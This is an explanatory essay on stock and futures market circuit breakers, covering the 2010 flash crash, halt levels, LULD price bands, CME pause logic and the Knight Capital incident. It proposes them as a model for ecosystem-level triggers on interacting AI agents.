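# Market circuit breakers as a model for triggers on AI agent interactions

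## The 2010 flash crash and what a circuit breaker does

In financial markets, a circuit breaker is a rule, fixed in advance, that automatically slows or stops trading when a measured quantity, usually a price, passes a set level. The United States has two main ones for shares. A market-wide halt stops trading in every US stock after a large enough fall in a share index, and price bands keep trades in a single stock close to its recent average price. Regulators tightened the halt and introduced the bands after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. Both rules respond to prices in the same way whichever algorithms are trading. Separate rules limit the firms and their software.

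The design matters to anyone planning for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling software tools, sending messages or paying for things, with limited human involvement at each step. When large numbers of agents from different companies interact, they may cause problems even if none of them is faulty. An ecosystem-level trigger is a circuit breaker that responds to the combined behaviour of many agents, rather than to a property of any one agent or model. Markets are close to a worked example, because fairly simple trading programs from many firms have already produced a collapse, and regulators could examine the records account by account afterwards.

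### From the first order to the five-second pause

The markets were already having a bad day before the flash crash began. Investors were worried about Greece's finances, the British election and a coming US jobs report, according to testimony by the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The fund owned shares, and selling futures would offset its losses if shares fell. Staff of the SEC and of the CFTC, the futures regulator, described the sequence of events in their official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), but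 did not name the fund. The press identified it as Waddell & Reed, as the economist Donald Marron noted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

The fund used an algorithm to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no price limit or timetable. The fund had sold on this scale once in the preceding year, placing some orders by hand and using algorithms based on price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then and about 20 minutes this time.

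High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell at very high speed and hold little at any moment, probably bought the first batches. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, near the most they ever kept, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, which was over a third of all volume and about seventy times the reduction in their holding.

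The fund's algorithm based its selling pace on trading volume, which created a feedback loop. As it sold, other traders passed the contracts among themselves, volume rose, and the algorithm sold faster, though the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

A toy model shows how strong such a loop can get. Suppose other traders would exchange *B* contracts a minute whatever the algorithm did, and that each contract it sells leads them to pass *k* more among themselves. If it sells *S* contracts in one minute, total volume for that minute is *B* + (1 + *k*)*S*, and in the next minute it sells

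0.09 × *B* + 0.09 × (1 + *k*) × *S*

Whether the algorithm's sales level off, and where, depends on the factor 0.09 × (1 + *k*). At *k* = 0 they level off at just under 10 percent of *B*. At *k* = 5 the factor is 0.54 and they level off at nearly 20 percent, so the loop doubles the selling. Once *k* passes about 10 the factor exceeds 1, and sales grow every minute until the order runs out. These values of *k* are illustrative rather than measured, and the real *B* was not constant. But the model does show that a price limit, which the algorithm lacked, would have made a falling price slow the selling.

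Meanwhile, buyers were leaving the E-mini market. Buyers there post standing offers at stated prices, and the quantity on offer is the market's depth. By 2:45:28, offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the depth at the start of the day. Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price gaps between markets, had also spread the selling to the stock market by then. They bought the cheap futures and sold SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, or the individual stocks in the index.

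At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the Stop Logic, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Many traders leave stop orders in the market, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to some level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The Stop Logic checks whether the latest trade would start a run of stop orders that would carry the price outside a fixed range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way, or roughly half a percent. If so, it stops matching buyers with sellers. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, and the market then reopens with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 *Journal of Finance* study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes the mechanism in detail. The Stop Logic had already tripped several times in the E-mini during the financial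 crisis in the autumn of 2008.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied, and shortly afterwards the E-mini began to climb, with SPY following.

### The stocks that kept falling

Individual stocks had no such pause, and many kept falling. At 2:42 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, was about 3.9 percent below the previous day's close. It lost another 573 points in the next five minutes and reached its low at 2:47, more than a minute after the futures had reopened. The total fall of 9.16 percent was too small to reach the first level of the market-wide halt then in force, so the only circuit breaker that covered every US stock did not trip.

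An index can also hide much larger falls in individual stocks. The CFTC and SEC staffs' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published twelve days after the crash, reports that about 86 percent of securities reached lows less than 10 percent below their 2:40 prices. The other 14 percent fell further, and some traded at one penny. Those penny trades came from "stub quotes", which dealers post at absurd prices to meet a duty to quote some price, without expecting anyone to accept. Once the real offers had gone, a sell order with no price limit could match with a stub quote. Many such orders were small investors' stop orders, which the fall itself had activated, creating a second feedback loop within single stocks.

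The preliminary report also considered whether slowing trade on only one venue had made the crash worse, a possibility relevant to the design of any local brake. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in a stock when its price moved too fast, but other venues trading the same stock had different rules and kept trading. Some people suggested that the slowdown had done harm by sending orders to venues with fewer buyers. Others thought it had helped, because new buyers arrived in New York during the pause. The staffs left the question open in May 2010.

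Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices 60 percent or more away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades. About 70 percent of the US securities that fell by that much were exchange-traded funds, baskets of assets that trade like a single stock. By 3:08 the E-mini and most securities had nearly returned to their prices before the drop.

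### Arguments over the cause

The May report found no evidence of a "fat finger" error (someone typing the wrong number), hacking or terrorism, though the staffs could not completely rule these out. By the end of September they had settled on the explanation above, that a huge sell order was badly executed in a market already short of buyers. In his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton welcomed the September report and concluded from it that there was "no one culprit".

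CME Group, which owns the exchange, objected the next day. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million E-minis traded on 6 May, and that the fund accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. It also argued that the order was a legitimate hedge, that other traders did not know its size, and that more than half of it went through while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in this argument, since the order ran on its platform and under its safeguards, but its figures still have to be addressed.

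Part of the answer is that the order should be compared with lasting demand, not total volume. High-frequency traders were buying and selling the same contracts repeatedly, which inflated volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the minutes before the crash, the accounts that ended the day as large net sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than the large net buyers bought. The fund's algorithm sold about 35,000 between 2:32 and 2:45. The order was very large by that measure, and the staffs noted that it produced the largest change in any trader's daily position in the E-mini that year. The "less than 5 percent" figure is also roughly what the 9 percent rule would give when volume nearly doubles from one minute to the next, because 9 percent of the old minute's volume is about 5 percent of the new minute's.

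CME Group's point about the rally is harder to dismiss. If the algorithm sold 35,000 contracts during the decline, it sold the other 40,000 between 2:45 and about 2:51, when it finished. It was therefore selling more than twice as fast during the rally as during the decline, but the price rose because buyers had returned. Heavy selling alone can't fully explain the crash.

CME Group credits the pause with bringing buyers back, and the timing fits. But this was one afternoon, there is no comparable market that didn't pause, and such a low price might have attracted buyers within the next few seconds anyway.

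Others doubted that the sell order played any role. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation had not convinced everyone in the business. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never submitted orders that would execute immediately against existing offers to buy, which would mean that it waited for buyers and did not push the price down itself. That argument fails if Menkveld and Yueshen, two academics who examined the fund's trades, are right that half of its sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately at whatever price is available.

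Kirilenko and colleagues studied high-frequency traders using records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, across more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, and labelled the 16 busiest of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They based the labels only on the three days before the crash, so that trading on 6 May could not affect them. They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price.

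Market Makers normally bought as the price fell and sold as it rose, but this pattern changed on 6 May. High Frequency Traders normally bought in the same seconds as the price rose and sold as it fell, and they continued to do so during the crash. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, while the sell order was for 75,000.

Successive versions of the same study describe the role of high-frequency traders differently. In May 2011, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. In the May 2014 version, the same researchers wrote that these firms contributed by "demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants", meaning that they got to the remaining offers first. In the 2017 abstract, they report only that the firms' trading pattern did not change. These findings are compatible, because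 a trading pattern that does no harm on a normal day can worsen a fall in prices. The 2017 analysis makes no causal claim, and its data cover only completed trades, so it cannot show who withdrew their offers or when.

### A collapse that nobody ordered

It is hard to find a participant who meant to crash the market. The fund wanted a hedge, high-frequency firms were keeping their holdings small as usual, arbitrageurs were buying the cheaper of two equivalent assets, and small investors had left instructions meant to protect them. Some trading that day was in bad faith. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel, and US authorities linked his orders to the conditions behind the crash. But spoofing makes money from small price movements and does not require a crash.

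This is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent such events by inspecting participants. The evidence from Kirilenko and colleagues suggests that a monitor watching the 16 busiest accounts for changes in behavior would have found none. A check on the fund's order before it ran might have flagged the missing price limit, but similar orders had gone through without a crash. The clear warnings were in measures of the market as a whole, such as the loss of market depth and the speed of the fall, and a rule based on one of those measures paused the E-mini.

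The same could happen among AI agents. For example, a hundred companies might each instruct a purchasing agent to order a fixed share of whatever the others bought in the last minute, to avoid missing out on a scarce part. Each instruction is sensible, and anyone testing one agent alone would see it behave well. Together, the agents would repeat the fund's loop, with buying instead of selling. An ecosystem-level trigger would have to monitor the agents' total orders.

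### Two other meanings of the term

In software, a "circuit breaker" is code that sits between a program and a service it calls. If too many calls fail, the code stops sending them for a while and returns an error immediately. Later it lets a trial call through to check whether the service has recovered. Stock exchanges had a similar rule in 2010 that let them stop routing orders to another exchange if it repeatedly failed to answer within a second. Two exchanges did this to NYSE Arca shortly before 2:40 on the day of the crash, and some people later blamed them for draining buyers from the market. A software circuit breaker reacts to failures on one connection, so it may not trip in a runaway loop among agents, where every connection may be working perfectly.

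In AI research, "circuit breaker" also refers to a training method published in 2024. It trains a language model to divert its internal activity when that activity starts to resemble patterns that lead to harmful output, so that the model produces something useless instead. The method works inside one model, on what that model is about to write. It would not stop the purchasing agents above, because they write only orders for parts, which are not harmful output.

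## How market-wide halts and price bands are triggered

The two main US circuit breakers for shares differ mainly in the baseline they use. The market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. The price bands, known as limit up-limit down (LULD), compare each stock's price with its own average over the past five minutes, so they depend on how fast that stock is moving.

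### The market-wide halt

A fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous close is a Level 1 decline, 13 percent is Level 2 and 20 percent is Level 3. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, today's levels are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. A Level 1 or Level 2 decline stops trading in every US stock for at least 15 minutes, and a Level 3 decline stops it for the rest of the day. Rises in the index never trigger a market-wide halt.

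Levels 1 and 2 can each trip only once a day, as NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains. In the example, the index could cross 5,580 repeatedly after the first halt without triggering another. The next halt would come at 5,220.

From 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close, only a Level 3 decline halts trading, probably because restarting takes time. A halt at 3:24 would end at 3:39 at the earliest, and the New York exchanges hold no reopening auctions after 3:50. A stock that hasn't reopened by then stays halted until the closing auction.

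Several bodies must act for the halt to work. An exchange that lists stocks determines and announces that the index has crossed a level. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, must then stop off-exchange trading under its rule *6121. Trading Halts Due to Extraordinary Market Volatility*. The options exchanges also stop trading, under their own rules.

The link to the futures market is weaker because CME does not subscribe to the data feeds that carry the halt messages. Instead, NYSE opens a conference call when a halt looks likely, and CME staff on the call manually halt futures trading when they hear that the index has crossed the trigger level. This took about a minute each time in March 2020, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021).

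CME also limits how far S&P 500 futures can fall before the stock market opens. The limit used to be 5 percent, so futures could reach it overnight even though stocks halt only after a 7 percent fall. CME raised the limit to 7 percent in October 2020, at the request of a task force of exchanges, regulators and securities firms.

Trading restarts one stock at a time. During the halt, traders can enter and cancel orders for a reopening auction on the exchange that lists the stock. After 15 minutes, the exchange matches the waiting orders at a single price. At the New York Stock Exchange, a trading firm assigned to the stock can run the auction by hand if it needs human judgment, so some stocks open late. Two sister exchanges, NYSE Arca and NYSE American, run electronic auctions and accept only prices within set limits, called collars. If the auction price falls outside the collars, the system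 widens them and tries again five minutes later.

Other venues generally wait for the listing exchange to reopen a halted stock before they resume trading it. Under an earlier version of FINRA's rule, if the listing exchange hasn't reopened the stock within 15 minutes of the end of the halt, FINRA may let off-exchange trading resume once the stock is trading on another exchange.

### How the levels changed after 1987

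In 1988, after the crash of 19 October 1987, the SEC approved the first rules for market-wide halts. Trading would stop for one hour if the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. The SEC cut the halts to 30 and 60 minutes in 1996 and raised the levels to 350 and 550 points in early 1997. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the SEC order that made today's version permanent, includes a history of the levels.

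Setting the levels in points was a mistake. As the index rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage fall, so the trigger grew more sensitive and regulators had to keep raising it. The halt first tripped on 27 October 1997, when 350 points was only 4.5 percent of the Dow. The original 250-point trigger would have been a fall of about 3.2 percent that day. Trading stopped for 30 minutes, and after it resumed the Dow fell through the second level, at 7 percent.

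The SEC switched to percentages in April 1998, with levels at 10, 20 and 30 percent. But the exchanges converted these into points only once a quarter, using the Dow's average close in the previous month. If the Dow rose 10 percent during the quarter, the "10 percent" level would equal about 9 percent of the current index.

The length of the 1998 halts also depended on the time of day. A 10 percent fall stopped trading for an hour before 2:00 p.m. and for half an hour between 2:00 and 2:30, but did not stop it after 2:30. A 20 percent fall stopped trading for two hours before 1:00 p.m., for one hour between 1:00 and 2:00, and for the rest of the day from 2:00 onwards. A 30 percent fall closed the market for the day, whatever the time.

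This timetable was still in force on 6 May 2010, when the Dow reached its low at 2:47 p.m. The fall did not trigger a halt, and a slightly deeper one would not have either, because the 10 percent level stopped applying at 2:30. Reaching any remaining level would have closed the market until the next morning.

In 2012 the SEC approved the current levels of 7, 13 and 20 percent. It also replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, required the exchanges to recalculate the levels daily, cut the shorter halts to 15 minutes and moved the afternoon cutoff to 3:25 p.m. Under these rules, a 9 percent fall in the S&P 500 at 2:47 p.m. would trigger Level 1.

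The trigger levels had not changed for 14 years, although the SEC had said in 1997 that it would work with the markets to review them at least once a year. The 2022 order is more specific. It requires the exchanges to report to the SEC within six months of any halt and to review the mechanism after any 5 percent fall, which is too small to halt trading.

### Price bands for single stocks

A market-wide halt can't help a stock that collapses on its own, as many did in the 2010 flash crash. The exchanges then introduced single-stock circuit breakers on a trial basis, and in April 2011 they filed the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) plan with the SEC to replace them. LULD began on 8 April 2013 and became permanent in 2019. The details below come from the plan text the SEC published in June 2026, which includes the amendments for overnight trading.

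The calculation starts with the reference price, which is the plain average price of a stock's qualifying trades over the previous five minutes. A body called the processor, which combines the quotes and trades from all exchanges, works it out. Each stock also has a percentage, *p*, that sets the width of its bands:

lower band = reference price × (1 − *p*)

upper band = reference price × (1 + *p*)

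The processor recalculates the average continuously but issues new bands only when the average has moved at least 1 percent from the current reference price. Each new reference price stays in effect for at least 30 seconds. The day's first reference price is normally the opening price on the exchange that lists the stock.

The width of a price band depends on the stock's previous closing price and tier. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, both indexes of large companies, and the more heavily traded exchange-traded funds. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

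| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More than $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Less than $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less |

Leveraged funds, which aim for a multiple of an index's daily move, have proportionally wider bands. A triple-leveraged fund that closed above $3 has a 30 percent band. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the bands double for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks at $3.00 or below. The LULD Operating Committee's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the exchanges' own review, found no need to change the widths.

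Because the reference price follows the market, the bands catch fast moves but not slow ones. Suppose a stock starts at $100 with a 5 percent band and falls by a steady $3 a minute, with trades evenly spaced. It reaches $95 after a minute and 40 seconds, before the average has moved far enough to shift the reference price. If it falls by $1 a minute instead, the five-minute average settles about $2.50 above the current price, and the reference price can be up to about another dollar higher. That gap never reaches 5 percent, so the stock could lose $20 in 20 minutes without a pause.

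The exchanges deliberately accepted that price bands can let a stock lose a fifth of its value gradually. The bands are meant to stop sudden jumps, and a stock may have good reason to fall that far.

### A stock that falls to its lower band

The times and quantities in this example are invented, but the steps follow the plan. Shares of a company in the S&P 500 have traded at almost exactly $100 all morning. The reference price is $100, so the bands are $95.00 and $105.00. Just before 11:00 a.m., a large sell order starts using up the standing offers to buy.

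- **11:00:00.** The highest bid, meaning the best price that any buyer offers, drops to $95.00. The cheapest seller asks $95.10. This is the first quote at the band, and it has no effect, because buyers are still willing to trade at a permitted price.
- **11:00:02.** Sellers have used up the bids at $95.00. The next bid is $94.90, which is below the band, so the processor shows it with a flag that nobody can trade against it. With the cheapest seller still at $95.10, the stock is in what the plan calls a straddle state. The listing exchange may pause a stock in this state if trading looks abnormal, but it doesn't have to, and no countdown is running.
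- **11:00:03.** A seller cuts the asking price to $95.00 for 2,000 shares. The best offer to sell now equals the lower band, which puts the stock in a limit state. A 15-second countdown starts, and the processor stops updating the reference price.
- **11:00:09.** A buyer takes 500 of the shares at $95.00. Trades at the band are allowed, and only trades beyond it are barred. The countdown continues, because 1,500 shares are still on offer.
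- **11:00:18.** The 15 seconds are up and the shares are still there. The listing exchange declares a five-minute trading pause, which covers every venue. Traders can still post bids and offers.
- **11:05:18.** The listing exchange tries to reopen the stock with an auction.

In a falling market, the lowest offer to sell, not the highest bid, determines when the countdown starts. When no one accepts an offer to sell at $95.00, the price would probably fall further if the rules allowed it.

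The stock could also have avoided a trading pause. Suppose the buyer at 11:00:09 takes all 2,000 shares, and the next seller asks $95.05. The limit state ends, and the processor immediately sets a new reference price by averaging the last five minutes of trades, including those made during the limit state. If there were 400 trades at $100 and 100 at an average of $96, the new reference price is $99.20 and the lower band is $94.24. The average has moved by less than 1 percent, which is too little for an ordinary update, but the processor always updates the reference price when a limit state ends. The bid at $94.90 is now inside the bands, and trading continues.

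In the main version of the example, the auction must set a single price for all trades. Suppose buyers want 4,000 shares at up to $98 and another 6,000 at up to $97, while sellers offer 3,000 shares at $96 or more and another 6,000 at $97 or more. At $96, sellers would offer only 3,000 shares, and at $98, buyers would want only 4,000. At $97, 9,000 shares trade, and buyers willing to pay more and sellers willing to take less have their orders filled completely. The reference price becomes $97, the bands become $92.15 and $101.85, and normal trading resumes.

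The bands don't apply to the auction, so the stock could have reopened below $95 if the orders had matched at a lower price. It could also hit its new lower band and pause again. A stock that reopened each time at the lower band that triggered the pause would be at about $81.45 after four pauses, a little over 21 minutes after the first limit state began. The pauses slow a fall and give buyers time to arrive, but they don't limit how far the stock can fall in a day.

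Under the plan, if the listing exchange can't reopen the stock because its systems have failed, other venues may resume trading without it once at least ten minutes have passed since the pause began. The reference price is then the band where the stock got stuck, $95 here, and for the first 30 seconds the bands are three times as wide, from $80.75 to $109.25. If a pause runs into the last ten minutes of the trading day, the exchange doesn't reopen the stock and goes straight to its closing auction.

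### Overnight bands without a pause

US stock exchanges are preparing to trade through most of the night, when the normal price-band procedure would not work well. In August 2026 the SEC approved a separate set of bands for 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). The exchanges expect to start using them on 6 December 2026.

The overnight bands are fixed for the whole session. Each listing exchange sets them beforehand from two prices, the official close and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 percent below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher. If a stock closes at $100 and drops to $90 that evening on bad results, its overnight bands are $72 and $120. If the exchange used only the closing price, the lower band would be $80, 11 percent below the evening price.

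The band must also extend at least $3 in each direction for stocks that closed at $1 or more, and at least $1 for cheaper ones. A $10 stock that doesn't move after the close can therefore trade between $7 and $13, even though 20 percent of its price is only $2.

Venues must prevent trades outside the overnight bands. Hitting a band does not start a countdown or a pause. The listing exchange may halt a stock if it judges a halt necessary, but that halt lasts for the rest of the overnight session. The exchanges told the SEC that they preferred not to stop trading automatically because they expect too few buyers and sellers early in the session for a reopening auction to work.

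Using data from Blue Ocean, a venue that already trades overnight, the exchanges estimate that the new bands would affect about one security a day. The estimate is rough because Blue Ocean already rejects orders 20 percent away from the last price, so the exchanges had to use 18 percent as a stand-in, and because data from ordinary nights can't be used to predict what would happen in a crisis. The exchanges plan to replace the fixed bands with sliding, possibly narrower ones, and expect to submit that proposal in time for the change to start by the end of 2027.

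### Stop Logic and Velocity Logic

Stocks and futures have different trading pauses. CME's pauses for futures last seconds rather than minutes, and one of them is triggered by an anticipated price move.

The Stop Logic, which paused the E-mini in 2010, is the trigger that acts on predicted trades. Suppose the E-mini trades at 1,065 and the permitted range extends six points below, to 1,059. A new sell order would trade at 1,064 and activate a batch of stop orders there. With few buyers, those would trade down to 1,061 and activate more, which would trade down to 1,057. The exchange's computer can calculate this from orders already in the system, and it stops matching orders before the chain runs because the chain would end below 1,059.

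The calculation works only because CME holds the stop orders. If traders' own programs were waiting to sell at 1,064 and CME had no record of those planned sales, the calculation would not predict them.

Velocity Logic partly fills that gap because it needs no information about future orders. According to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, it detects when a price has moved, up or down, by more than a set number of ticks (the smallest price steps) within a set time. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes this time window as extremely small. A 20-point move within a second might trigger it, but the same move spread over an hour would not.

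The response depends on the order that caused the move. If it was a market order, or another order that had to be filled at once or not at all, the system cancels the rest of it and the market stays open. Otherwise the system briefly stops matching orders, though traders can still enter, change and cancel them. For share-index, metal, energy, Treasury and currency futures, a trip in the main contract stops matching in the whole group of related contracts. Matching in the related options also stops, and resumes a few seconds after the futures do. The delay gives options traders time to see the new futures price, which affects the price of their options.

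For slower moves, CME uses "dynamic circuit breakers," which limit how far a contract's price can move within a longer period, usually an hour. The limits shift with the market during the day, but their width is typically a percentage of the previous day's settlement price, the official closing value of a futures contract.

### The parts of a circuit breaker

All of these rules have the same basic parts, and a rule missing any of them is incomplete. The table lists the parts for three of the rules.

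| Part | Market-wide halt | Price bands in regular hours | Velocity Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | S&P 500 | Best bid and offer for one stock | Price of a futures contract |
| Baseline | Previous day's close | Average price over five minutes | Price a short, set time earlier |
| Trip level | Fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | Usually 5% or 10%, up or down | A set number of ticks, up or down |
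| Waiting period | None | 15 seconds | None |
| Action | Stop all stocks for 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Bar trades outside the bands, then pause the stock | Cancel the order or stop matching |
| Restart procedure | Auction in each stock | Auction, then a new reference price | Resume automatically after a set time |
| Operator | Listing exchanges, FINRA and CME staff | Processor, listing exchange and all venues | CME |

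A badly chosen baseline can do as much damage as a badly chosen trip level. In the 1990s the exchanges measured the right thing, a fall in a major index, but they set the trigger at a fixed number of points, which was a different percentage fall each year. A moving baseline avoids that problem but misses slow falls. LULD has this weakness and the market-wide halt doesn't, which is one reason for having both.

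A waiting period filters out brief disturbances, such as one seller who crosses the band and finds a buyer two seconds later. LULD can wait 15 seconds because the bands block worse prices during that time. The market-wide halt has no such limit on the index, so a 15-second wait would let the market fall further. A designer who wants a waiting period needs a partial limit that takes effect first.

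The action a trigger sets off and the way trading restarts have to suit each other. A five-minute pause suits a stock with enough buyers and sellers for a reopening auction, and the exchanges dropped the automatic pause for the hours when they doubted there would be enough.

The operator also needs authority that the participants can't refuse. LULD splits that authority among several parties. The processor calculates the bands, the listing exchange declares the pause, and every trading venue has to block the forbidden trades. Each exchange has to adopt a rule binding its members to the plan, and can leave only with the SEC's approval.

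## Why the triggers watch prices rather than algorithms

A regulator who wants to prevent another flash crash can write three kinds of rules. Outcome rules, such as the market-wide halt and LULD, apply to the state of the market. Conduct rules limit what a firm may do, such as how large an order it may send. Algorithm rules cover the trading software, including its design, its testing and whether officials may read its source code.

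An outcome rule, a conduct rule or an algorithm rule might have caught the mutual fund's sell order on 6 May 2010. CME's Stop Logic, an outcome rule, did pause trading in the E-mini. A conduct rule might have blocked the order because it had no price limit. An algorithm rule might have required the fund to test how its program would respond if trading volume rose without any new buyers.

### What a price trigger doesn't need to know

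An exchange can calculate a price band without knowing anything about the programs that are trading. This is a large advantage, because even full access to a program may not reveal its effect. The fund's selling rule was easy to understand, but its danger depended on how often other traders would resell the same contracts, and the fund's code contained no information about that.

Price triggers also cover strategies that nobody has thought of yet. A 5 percent band works the same way whether the seller uses a formula from 2010 or a language model from 2026, so regulators don't have to rewrite it whenever the technology changes.

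Because the triggers watch prices, frightened investors selling over the phone can also set off a market-wide halt, and nobody has to decide which trades count as automated. That decision is difficult. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, offered guidance on it in February 2026. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, ESMA counts trading as algorithmic even when people intervene, as long as an algorithm sets any one parameter of the order for a purpose other than routing or post-trade processing. A trader who picks the stock and the quantity but lets a program pick the price would be trading algorithmically.

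### What a price trigger misses

Price triggers act late. LULD doesn't block any trades until a stock reaches the edge of its band, and by then people who sold on the way down have already lost money. In 2010 the exchanges cancelled only the most extreme trades, so a small investor whose stop order sold a stock at half its earlier price was stuck with the loss.

A price trigger also can't identify who caused a fall. A pause applies equally to the firm with the faulty program and to everyone else, and that program may still be running when trading resumes. After the flash crash, the CFTC and SEC staffs took almost five months to publish their explanation.

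Some disruptions may not show up in prices. Too many messages can slow or close the connections into an exchange even if prices are calm. In September and October 2019, messages surged in the market for Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on US dollar interest rates, and the volume of data reportedly grew tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. CFTC commissioner Rostin Behnam described the episode in a statement attached to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), and argued that mandatory message limits could have prevented it. In the same document, the chairman, Heath Tarbert, acknowledged that the CFTC's rules on market disruptions had generally focused on sudden price swings.

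### Limits on firms

US regulators never relied on price triggers alone. The advisory committee that the CFTC and SEC convened after the Flash Crash recommended price bands for nearly all shares. It also wanted firms to show they had evaluated how their algorithms would behave in volatile markets, as the trade publication FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported.

The SEC's main conduct rule is the market access rule, which covers brokers that can trade directly on exchanges. Some brokers had let customers send orders under the broker's identity without any checks, a practice called "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

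Under the rule, brokers must check orders before they reach the market and block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. With few exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The limits apply whether a person or a program sends the order, so conduct rules, like price triggers, need not depend on the technology used.

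The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, more than three months before the flash crash. It cited the crash when it adopted the final version that November.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, about a year after most of the rule took effect, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error. Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

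Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market, and a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting started the new code on seven servers, but on the one the technician missed, it started Power Peg.

Power Peg was designed to send small orders until it had filled a customer's larger one. But in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares, and nobody retested Power Peg. Without the count, it kept sending orders. The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

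Price triggers did not stop Knight's orders, which continued for 45 minutes even though the exchanges were already testing single-stock circuit breakers. Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, so the effects on a broad index would have largely cancelled out. In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight made up more than 20 percent of the trading and contributed to a price move of more than 5 percent.

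A working conduct limit would have stopped Knight almost immediately. The runaway trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, which they passed in about a second if the positions grew at a steady pace. But Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders, so employees had to spot the problem on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. They then tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

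More careful handling of the software could also have prevented the loss. The SEC noted that a second technician checking the installation might have found the missed server. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the market access rule after listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked, but they had not considered what would happen if the firm's order-sending system malfunctioned. A conduct rule requires each firm to build its own safeguards, and some will build them badly, whereas an exchange can apply a price band to everyone at once.

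But a conduct rule does let regulators hold someone responsible. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first case the SEC brought under the rule, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*.

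### Testing and kill functions in Europe

The EU has rules specifically for algorithmic trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to test an algorithm before using it, in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Before launch, the firm must also set limits on the algorithm's orders and positions, and on how many instruments and venues it trades. Once a year, the firm must test its systems at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months.

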